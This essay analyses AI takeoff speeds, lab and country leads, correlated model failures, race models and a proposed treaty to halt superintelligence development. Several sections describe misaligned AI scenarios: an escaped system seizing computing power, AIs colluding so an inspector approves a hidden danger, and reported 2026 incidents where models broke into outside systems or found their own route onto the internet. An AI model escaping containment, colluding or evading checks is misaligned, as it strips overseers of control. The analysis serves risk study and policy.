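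In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that within a few months he had found an important flaw in one of the original essay's key arguments, and he revised his overall view. The original essay is therefore better evidence that gradual progress could produce a dominant power than that it is likely to.

It is hard to judge whether leaks would keep up with research. Once AI systems do the research, fewer people know the secrets, so foreign governments have fewer researchers to recruit. But companies have to sell products to earn revenue, and rivals can learn a lot from those products.

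### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leading country could become dominant through economic growth alone. Countries' economies have mostly grown exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, growth might speed up as an economy gets bigger, because output would pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Davidson illustrates this with

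Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k is a constant. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 and don't trade. By the time the first has grown to 600, the second has reached only 100, so the first economy's share has gone from 60% to 86%. When the first reaches 6,000, its share is 98%.

A country with less than half of world output couldn't do this if all the others traded with one another, because together they would be the larger economy. The US has about 25%, but Davidson estimates that a gain on the rest of the world like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, since no country makes everything it needs, but the leader would soon recover if output later doubled every year or every week.

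Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph of how the model's performance rose with more computing power, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Other countries could also take apart any robot or chip they bought to learn how to copy it. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably still outgrow the others, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

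A leading country would find it harder to dominate others if it had several competing AI companies. If the United States led, for example, its companies would want to sell their AI to German manufacturers, who could use it to build robots in Germany, and those robots could build the next generation there. Competition would also hold down prices, so the manufacturers might keep most of the gains, whereas a single American company could charge monopoly prices.

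Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which Davidson thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. Suppose a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would have to double its machinery and buildings about every month to overtake the rest of the world, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson first estimated that each doubling would take about a year after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because a software intelligence explosion would give the company much better AI than AGI.

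The kind of intelligence explosion also affects how long a lead lasts. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish feedback loops in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or produces more chips, each with its own time lag. A software-only loop could stay inside one company's data centres. Making more chips requires factories and suppliers in several countries, which gives those countries influence and rivals time to respond.

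### What the analyses assume

Most analyses give some idea of how fast takeoff will be. Far fewer argue for a particular length of lead, although the ratio of lead time to takeoff time depends on both.

| Analysis | Takeoff | Lead | Are the values argued for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Possibly days or weeks | A few months to a few years | Both |
| Yudkowsky | Possibly hours or days | Unstated | Takeoff only |
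| Christiano | Years | Unstated, but rivals are close | Takeoff only |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Like the Industrial Revolution, but 10–100 times faster | 0.3–3 years | Both, from historical cases |
| Davidson's computing model | About four years from AI that can do 20% of jobs | Unstated | Takeoff only |
| Situational Awareness | A decade of research on algorithms in about a year | Two years | Takeoff; the lead is a goal |
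| *AI 2027* | About a year | Two to six months | Both, as a forecast |
| *AI 2040* | About five years from expert-level AI | Almost none | Both are policy choices |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Months to years | Unstated | Takeoff, from other people's projections |
| Barnett and Scher | Under a decade, perhaps much less | Unstated | Takeoff only |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No sudden takeoff; AI takes decades to spread | Unstated | Slow adoption only |

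### How long leads last now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. According to *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that summarises figures from METR and Anthropic, the longest horizon rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. On average, it doubled about every 3.2 months.

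METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models have reached that limit, so the measure people most often use to look for an acceleration could now miss one. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into power, because a model that fails half the time on a long task may still need a person to check everything it does.

Epoch AI, a research institute, instead combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. None of the next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, stayed on top for 100 days, and their median time there was about seven weeks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.2 months, a model with a seven-week lead can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long.

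These figures probably make leads look shorter than they are. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts models instead of companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch dates each lead from the model's release, which leaves out anything the company has been using privately.

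Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long a company can keep a given level of AI to itself. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months on cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although technical problems at the companies that host open models may make those models look worse on private tests. A writer at Interconnects, an AI newsletter, expects open models to stay close behind mainly in coding, while closed models keep learning to do more valuable work.

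The gap between countries is somewhat longer. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its data ran to December 2025, but more recent scores fit the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, just below the 153.4 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier. At the current pace of doubling, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks four to five times as long. *AI 2027* forecast that the main Chinese company would be about six months behind in mid-2026, which has held up well.

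### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

These leads would matter far more if AI research sped up sharply, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this may have begun. The company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how Claude, its AI model, has taken over parts of its own development. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code.

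*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how much AI raises workers' productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. People may be poor judges of this, and a 2025 experiment with experienced programmers found that AI made them less productive. *AI 2027* assumed that AI would make algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. The survey figures are roughly that size, but a worker who produces twice as much code may not improve algorithms twice as fast.

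Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out when progress would accelerate by itself, meaning without any growth in people or computing power. The loop in which better algorithms and better AI improve each other speeds up if

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1.

They put the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They put the last at 6.5, meaning that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 ECI points. To keep progress from slowing, those 6.5 points must increase research effort about 2.7-fold, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

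Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9% to productivity. Research would have had to become about nine times as productive to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high, but they expect each new point to add more.

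The result is sensitive to the first term. Another estimate the paper cites has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changed, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the paper's figure for what AI already adds. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calculation as a first draft and doesn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

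*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that whether gains from self-improvement keep growing depends on how large each improvement is relative to the one that led to it, a ratio much like the reproduction number of a disease. If each improvement leads to another half as large, a 1% gain eventually adds up to about 2% and stops. If each leads to one 1.2 times as large, the gains keep growing until further progress becomes too difficult. A company could double its research speed by hiring more people without changing this ratio, so faster research alone would not determine whether the gains keep growing.

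Bottlenecks might also make an acceleration brief. If training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help people pick apples, because so far the agents have mostly made the easy improvements.

METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% speedup took them about 16 hours. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on one of the record versions, and they made only small contributions. But the models started from a version people had already optimised heavily, so most of the easy improvements were gone.

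Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in areas such as software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, than in everything at once. A company could then be far ahead in AI research without being able to run a war or an economy. But they warn that if progress accelerated, small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in power.

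### Which verdicts this favours

The measurements support analyses that expect several projects to stay close together for now. Leads of a few weeks between models and several months between countries are too short for anyone to dominate unless takeoff is much faster than present progress. Governments therefore still seem to have some choice over how many projects reach the frontier, as Forethought believes.

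Epoch estimates that the US leads China by about seven months on average, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate but far short of the two years Aschenbrenner wants. If AI progress accelerated sharply, a seven-month lead would be more decisive militarily, but people would have no more time to check that the AI is safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja's case for several states deterring one another depends on governments noticing when a rival's AI research starts to run away. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, and almost no evidence for the most important number in their calculation. Intelligence agencies may know more than economists, but the warning signs will be hard to read if even friendly researchers can't measure them.

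Past progress also can't rule out the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expects, since progress could look gradual until AI no longer needed human researchers. Bostrom's argument about dangerous technologies and Kulveit's about institutions that no longer need people don't require anyone to have a lead. A close race doesn't make a misaligned AI safe either. If the leader builds one, a rival seven weeks behind may have AI almost as capable, but that helps only if the rival can use it to stop the first system before the damage is done.

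## Whether one misaligned system is enough for disaster

Writers who want fewer AI projects, or none, usually assume that rivals couldn't stop a misaligned system in time, so every extra project adds risk. Writers who think aligned systems could contain a misaligned one, such as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, see each extra project as both a risk and a possible defense. Neither assumption covers disasters that involve no rogue system, such as Critch's production web.

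Some people think one vicious owner could cause a disaster even if AI obeys its owners perfectly. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines obedient AGI spreading to many groups, each of which has to decide whether to attack before the others do. The first attacker would probably win, because its AI could hide while rapidly improving its own intelligence and weapons. The essay therefore expects whoever controls the first AGI to attempt what Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, even if it is risky.

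### Five projects instead of one

Suppose that each project has a 10% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, and that a lone project's failure always ends in disaster. With one project, the risk of disaster is 10%. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one failure is enough for disaster, five projects are about four times as dangerous as one. If disaster happens only when all five fail, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, which is one ten-thousandth of the risk with one project.

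If one failure is enough to cause disaster, each of five projects would need a risk of about 2.1% for their combined risk to equal the 10% risk of a single project.

These figures apply if the projects fail independently of one another. If all five build their systems in the same way, they may succeed or fail together. If they do, the risk is 10% whichever premise is right and however many projects there are.

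Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Four aligned systems might be able to restrain one misaligned system, but two might not be able to restrain three. Projects also share some causes of failure, such as a common training method, but not all. The middle column below assumes a 50% chance that a shared cause makes all five projects succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently.

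| Failures needed for disaster | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

In this example, shared causes of failure affect how much safer one arrangement is than the other, but not which one is safer. They most weaken the hope that having many systems provides safety. When half the risk is shared, the chance that all five systems fail rises 5,000-fold, while the chance that at least one fails falls by less than half.

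The table also keeps each project's risk at 10%, although competition might raise it. If disaster takes two independent failures, five projects become as dangerous as a single project at 10% when each one's risk reaches about 11%. If it takes three, they reach that point at about 25%. Spreading the technology therefore leaves much room for each project's risk to rise only if most of the systems would have to fail to cause disaster.

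The number of misaligned systems is a crude measure of danger, because one that controls half of the world's computing power could be more dangerous than four small ones.

### Why AI systems might fail together

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to be very similar to one another, a property alignment researchers call "homogeneity". Training a model costs far more than running it, so most companies will probably adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. A government or company that does train its own has a reason to copy whatever already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Once AI systems help build their successors, they may also pass on their own alignment, good or bad.

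If this is right, aligned and misaligned systems of similar power will rarely exist at the same time. A hundred companies could share the frontier for a decade, with no sudden takeoff, and the outcome would still depend on whether the first advanced system was aligned. There would also be no honest system from another company to expose a deceptive one.

The argument is weakest where it infers similar alignment from similar algorithms. Companies adapt models to different tasks with different data, which might change the models' behavior in important ways. Adaptation may have less effect on a very general system, since it mostly specifies which task to do. Developers could also learn from the first system's faults, so later systems might be better aligned. Even if every system were misaligned, they might have different goals.

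Some evidence suggests that current models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random picks among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so models may become less independent as they improve.

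Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers' judgements had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. About 20% received none, although some employers would have drawn the same model. The researchers also found that a model acting as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This bias is a problem for plans like *AI 2040*, in which AIs from several companies watch one another.

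Consulting several models may add little to consulting one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

But models that write differently seem to share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how much text from one helps a program compress text from another. They then scored how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other sets of questions, where zero meant no more often than chance. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and those that wrote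 least alike scored 0.086, so even the most different pairs shared errors more often than chance.

A wrong answer in a quiz is very different from a hostile goal, and these studies don't show that misaligned systems would arise together. They do suggest that five companies count as fewer than five independent attempts, and that they count as more if they use different methods than if they license the same model.

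### Four companies and one contractor

Over seven weeks in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, the Israeli company Irregular ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and its error gave the models access to the internet. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributed all four companies' breaches to the same issue.

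If each company had an independent 10% chance of such an incident in a given quarter, all four would have one at the same time only once in 10,000 quarters. One contractor's mistake made it easy for all four to have incidents at once. Constantin concludes that the incidents mostly reflect how companies manage a supplier, and much less four laboratories separately losing control of their models.

The incidents are also weak evidence about misaligned goals, because the testers had told the models to attack a target in what was supposed to be a simulation. But the contractor's error explains only why the models could reach real systems. Models from four companies then broke into those systems, which suggests that these models behave alike given the same opportunity. The Indian Express reported at least one exception, described in Anthropic's review, in which the company's model had a way onto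 the internet and chose not to pursue an attack.

OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI technology, during an internal test, and that incident did not come from Irregular's error. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported that in OpenAI's case an agent had found its own way onto the internet.

Outsiders may not know how much companies have in common until something goes wrong. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported in early August that Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Six weeks later, Google confirmed its own case. A government that required every AI company to use one approved tester would create the same weakness, although it might also get better tests.

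### Whether defenders can win

Whether one misaligned system is enough for disaster depends partly on whether aligned systems could stop it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers a hostile AI powerful enough to take over and a defensive AI of similar ability that does what its owners want. The defensive AI has to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does, while the hostile one can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto other people's computers.

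The essay compares several legal roles for a defensive AI. An AI working for a security company could do little outside its clients' systems. A police AI could act only after somebody had broken the law, and only in its own country. A military AI could act abroad but might start a war. If several countries have advanced AI, the system best able to stop a rogue AI may have no legal right to act where the rogue AI is.

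Defenders do have advantages. They can openly use money, staff and communication networks, and work with the authorities. They can also combine imperfect defences. If four independent safeguards each miss 30% of attacks, fewer than 1% of attacks get past all four (0.3⁴).

This works badly if the attacker can choose where to attack. Suppose defences hold 95% of the time in each of four areas, such as computer security, but only 50% of the time against engineered diseases, and failure in any one area is fatal. All five then hold only about 41% of the time, and perfecting the four stronger defences would raise this to just 50%. The essay calls its version of this point the "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defences elsewhere don't matter. This is true almost by definition, so the important question is whether such an area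 exists. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present. Better protection there, of the kind Buterin wants, would therefore do more for containment than further work on defences that are already strong.

The attacker might also be weaker than the defenders. A misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it within months may attack while its chances are still poor, because waiting means certain defeat. Such an attack could do great damage, but people would probably survive it and learn that their training methods were unsafe. If misaligned systems can wait until they are spread throughout the economy, there may be no early warning.

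The essay concludes that the balance is uncertain and that a world with many powerful AIs might face an existential threat even if researchers solved alignment. This is reasonable, because nobody has seen AI systems this capable fight one another.

### Whether AI systems would side with one another

Containment also fails if the systems meant to stop a rogue system join it. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. They could check that promises were sincere by reasoning about each other's code. People couldn't do this reliably, so they couldn't take part in the bargain.

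He applies the argument to plans in which one AI checks another's work. Suppose one superintelligence designs a machine and another inspects the design for hidden dangers. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any inspector that approved the design. The inspector would gain far more by accepting than by warning the humans, even if the two systems had nothing else in common.

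If Yudkowsky is right, having many misaligned systems with conflicting goals offers no protection, because they could strike a bargain that leaves humans out. But an aligned system would have no reason to accept such a bargain and might negotiate on humanity's behalf. His argument is therefore much stronger against playing misaligned AIs off against each other than against Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that a fraction of the systems will be aligned. If failures are mostly shared, however, there may be no aligned system at the negotiations, and his argument makes the bottom rows of the table less reassuring too.

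Cooperation between AI systems could be dangerous even if none of them were superintelligent. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. Drexler's argument that collusion between different systems is fragile is more convincing at that level of ability.

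Similar systems might find it easier to coordinate, so homogeneity could make both joint failure and collusion more likely. But similarity doesn't guarantee shared interests. Humans are built alike and still fight wars, and two identical AIs that each wanted to control the same data centre would be rivals. A conflict between evenly matched superintelligences could kill people, but it might also benefit them, because human help could decide who won and each side would have a reason to offer something in return.

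### Whether the defence comes in time

Even a capable and loyal defender can't stop an attack it detects too late. Suppose that a misaligned system escapes and takes over 0.1% of the world's computing power. If its share doubles every two weeks, it has about 1.6% after eight weeks, and defenders who control most of the rest have a good chance of stopping it. If its share doubles every four days, it has nearly all of it after 40 days. In practice, its growth would slow as it ran out of poorly protected computers, but the defenders' chances would still depend heavily on how soon they noticed.

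The 2026 incidents are discouraging because the warnings were slow. The incidents happened in May, according to Constantin, but Irregular didn't tell the developers until late July. That delay of about two months is longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays ahead, and it happened even though nobody was trying to hide the incidents, as a misaligned system would. The companies then told the public separately, with Google last. Rules requiring developers and testers to warn one another within days would shorten the delay whether there were two projects or ten. If there were only one project, it would have no rivals to warn, but also none to help defend against its system.

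## How hard alignment is, what competition does, and the case for a halt

Fast warnings help only after a system has gone wrong. How often systems go wrong depends on how hard alignment is, and changing the estimate of that difficulty can turn a case for several projects into a case for one, or for none.

The odds below are made up. In this example, several competing projects hurry, a single project without rivals can be careful, and a single project that succeeds has a 5% chance of making its owners permanent dictators.

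| Alignment is | Several hurried projects: takeover | One careful project: takeover | One careful project: takeover or dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Very hard | 99% | 95% | 95% |

If alignment is easy, hurrying adds little risk. AI mostly does what its owners want, so who owns it matters most, and several projects look safer than one. If alignment is moderately hard, working carefully lowers the risk by 40 points, and time becomes the most valuable resource. If alignment is very hard, working carefully lowers the risk by only four points, and people are in great danger as long as anyone keeps building advanced AI.

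In the middle row, a single project has the lower total risk only if it is careful. If it merged the western companies and then raced China, as Forethought fears, it would fail as often as the hurried projects. The total risk would then be 52.5%, slightly higher than if the companies stayed separate.

Forethought's estimate of misalignment risk puts it near the top of the table, Barnett and Scher are near the bottom, and Amodei is in the middle. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and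 complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. The complaint matters because the case for buying time depends on care making a large difference to the risk.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the worry about competition as a simple game. They assume the first advanced AI will be so powerful that only the winner's safety precautions matter.

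1. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

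Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains s × e by winning instead. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε. Teams therefore cut safety until s × e/µ equals 1/n, which gives

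s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if the result is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so merging teams doesn't reduce the danger if enmity rises enough to offset the smaller number. Six companies with an enmity of 0.3 are exactly as dangerous as two national projects with an enmity of 0.9.

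### When more teams help

Armstrong and his colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
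| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger or makes no difference. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, where five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At this level of enmity, the exception applies once µ, which measures how much skill matters, is above about 3.8.

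When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the gap between it and the second team. Call the gap Δ. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level of just under s − Δ, which would be worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stops trying when the two are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e.

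This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows more caution. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader 0.25 ahead takes half the possible precautions, and one 0.5 ahead takes all of them. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead, so in this case it always increases the danger.

AI companies today are probably closer to the public case than to the exception, since they sell their models and outside organisations rank them, though they keep their newest systems private for a while. The inspections that Hendrycks and Kokotajlo want would give rivals more information, which could make a race more dangerous. But inspections could also build trust, which lowers enmity, and Armstrong and his colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder agreements.

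### What the model leaves out

The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, although two American companies probably fear each other less than they fear a Chinese one. It also assumes that teams know one another's safety levels in equilibrium, and it goes directly to the result without modeling how the race develops over time. Commenters on *AI arms race*, a post about the model, suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that teams might want some safety anyway, because an unsafe system may not work well in the real world.

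In the model, the first AI determines the whole outcome, so no one can contain a failure, and extra teams can never help by stopping another team's misaligned system.

The model also leaves out alignment difficulty, because a team that takes full precautions always succeeds. Suppose instead that full precautions work only with probability a, so the winner succeeds with probability a × s. The gain and the loss from cutting safety shrink by the same factor, so teams choose the same s as before. In the example with µ = 1 and no information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 60% to 0% if a is 1, but only from 96% to 90% if a is 0.1.

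With odds that bad, every team would be better off if nobody entered the race, but the model doesn't include that choice.

### Stopping everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is an attempt to provide it. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published this draft treaty in November 2025. One of them, David Abecassis, was among the critics who doubted that threatened sabotage would work. Scher and his colleagues cite the race model when they describe AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem. They estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but let other countries continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

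These proponents of a halt think developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They also think nobody can predict when a system will become dangerous, so governments should halt development well before that point. Because nobody knows how long alignment will take, they want a halt that could last for decades, though they concede that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

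They don't claim that alignment is certain to fail. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their argument depends less on the bottom row of the table than it may seem. But a halt also has risks, and governments have to compare those with the risks of the best alternative, not with zero. Someone who thinks two careful years would reduce the risk from 10% to 1% would prefer AI 2040's plan, or even a national lead, to decades without more advanced AI.

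Aschenbrenner hopes to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and his colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also have to trust those early systems, or get honest work out of them without trusting them. They say that a company much more cautious than today's might manage this, but that nobody should be confident of it.

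### How inspectors would check

The draft treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². Several models from 2025 are over the upper limit, including DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations.

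As in AI 2040's plan, inspectors would have to find existing chips and track new ones. They could draw on power records, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The treaty would give them constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed monitoring devices that owners couldn't tamper with.

A limit on computing power would not be enough. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without permission. The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and his colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They say they dislike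 restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt work.

### Who would enforce it

A world with no frontier projects would still need someone to enforce the halt. The draft gives this power to an Executive Council whose initial members are the US and China. The council approves surprise inspections, sets the budget and appoints the head of the technical body that runs the system. Both members have to agree before it can act, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to advanced AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

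The two vetoes protect the US and China from each other but do little for anyone else. They also make the halt hard to lift, since either government could block any relaxation while both stayed in. The conditions for ending it might include a single, globally monitored AI project. The proposal would replace competition among developers with joint control by two states, and might eventually lead to a single developer.

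Scher and his colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects alignment to succeed. If alignment fails, nobody controls the superintelligence, and the comparison is between a surveillance system and extinction.

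### If the halt collapses

Davidson's objection to AI 2040, that a collapse would release stored-up progress, applies even more strongly to a longer halt. If the halt lasted ten years, and each year the stock of chips doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient, developers would have about 60 million times as much effective compute when the treaty failed as when it began.

The research ban is meant to remove most of that growth. If it worked perfectly, only the thousandfold growth in chips would remain, and that might be slower if companies couldn't use the chips to train better models. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the remaining chips would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, giving others time to intervene. They chose the more permissive version so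 that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good inspections and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

That answers the worry about a single cheater better than the worry about a general collapse. If the treaty collapsed, it would probably be because governments had lost the will to maintain it. Countries would then race again with far more computing power. They might also know much more about alignment, but the treaty would have limited researchers to studying weaker systems. Larsen defended AI 2040 by arguing that developers should pause when they have systems worth studying.

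Scher and his colleagues want to stop earlier because a model that can automate AI research would be dangerous even if nobody trained another one. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as what they trained, which would be much more invasive. The time for a halt that only restricts training may be running out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement but might soon be able to.

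### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise and would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change closely fits the race model, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

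OpenAI paused training twice after its systems broke out of their limits. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped some training of its most powerful models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, put the extra computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20% of what the monitored models use. If that overhead applied to everything a company did, and its computing power tripled every year, the monitoring would set it back about two months.

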